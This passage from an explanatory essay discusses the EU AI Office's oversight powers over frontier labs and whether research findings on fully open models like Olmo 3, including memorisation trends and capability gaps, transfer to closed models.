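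The EU already has some of the necessary powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations, including access to source code. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. She thinks access is necessary but not sufficient, because developers would still decide what counts as a conclusive test. The Commission has also said it won't check whether particular works were in the training data when it supervises the summaries, so the AI Office is unlikely to look for leaked benchmarks routinely.

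### Do findings about open models transfer?

If the strongest models stay closed, researchers have to study fully open ones and hope the results also apply to the closed ones. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones by Epoch AI's measure and 4.4 months behind by Mozilla's own. It calculates that closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The leading open-weight models don't come with their training data, so fully open models must be at least as far behind, and probably much further. Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 both came out in November 2025, and Claude solved 91.6% of the MuSR mysteries, compared with 66.0% for the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct. A larger Olmo would presumably do better, but the largest has only 32 billion weights.

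General trends may transfer between model families better than exact numbers. Memorisation rose with model size in all the families that Chen and colleagues compared, but Olmo 3 memorised a smaller share of its passages than OLMo 2 models of the same size, probably because it trained on more text. Some trends also stall or change direction. The researchers measured how much of a passage's opening a model needs before it can recite the rest. In OLMo 2, this amount fell as models grew to 7 billion weights, hardly changed between 7 and 13 billion, and fell again at 32 billion, so a prediction based only on the models up to 13 billion would have been wrong for the 32-billion model.

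GPT-6 Astra's training data also differs in kind from Olmo 3's. It includes conversations with users, work by paid professionals, and transcripts and captions from a collection of over a million hours of video. Some of the model's abilities may come from sources with no close equivalent in Olmo 3's corpus.

The problem is worst for the abilities people most want explained, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's ability to solve an Erdős problem. If no fully open model can produce a comparable proof, researchers can't search the training text behind one and can only study how weaker models solve easier problems.
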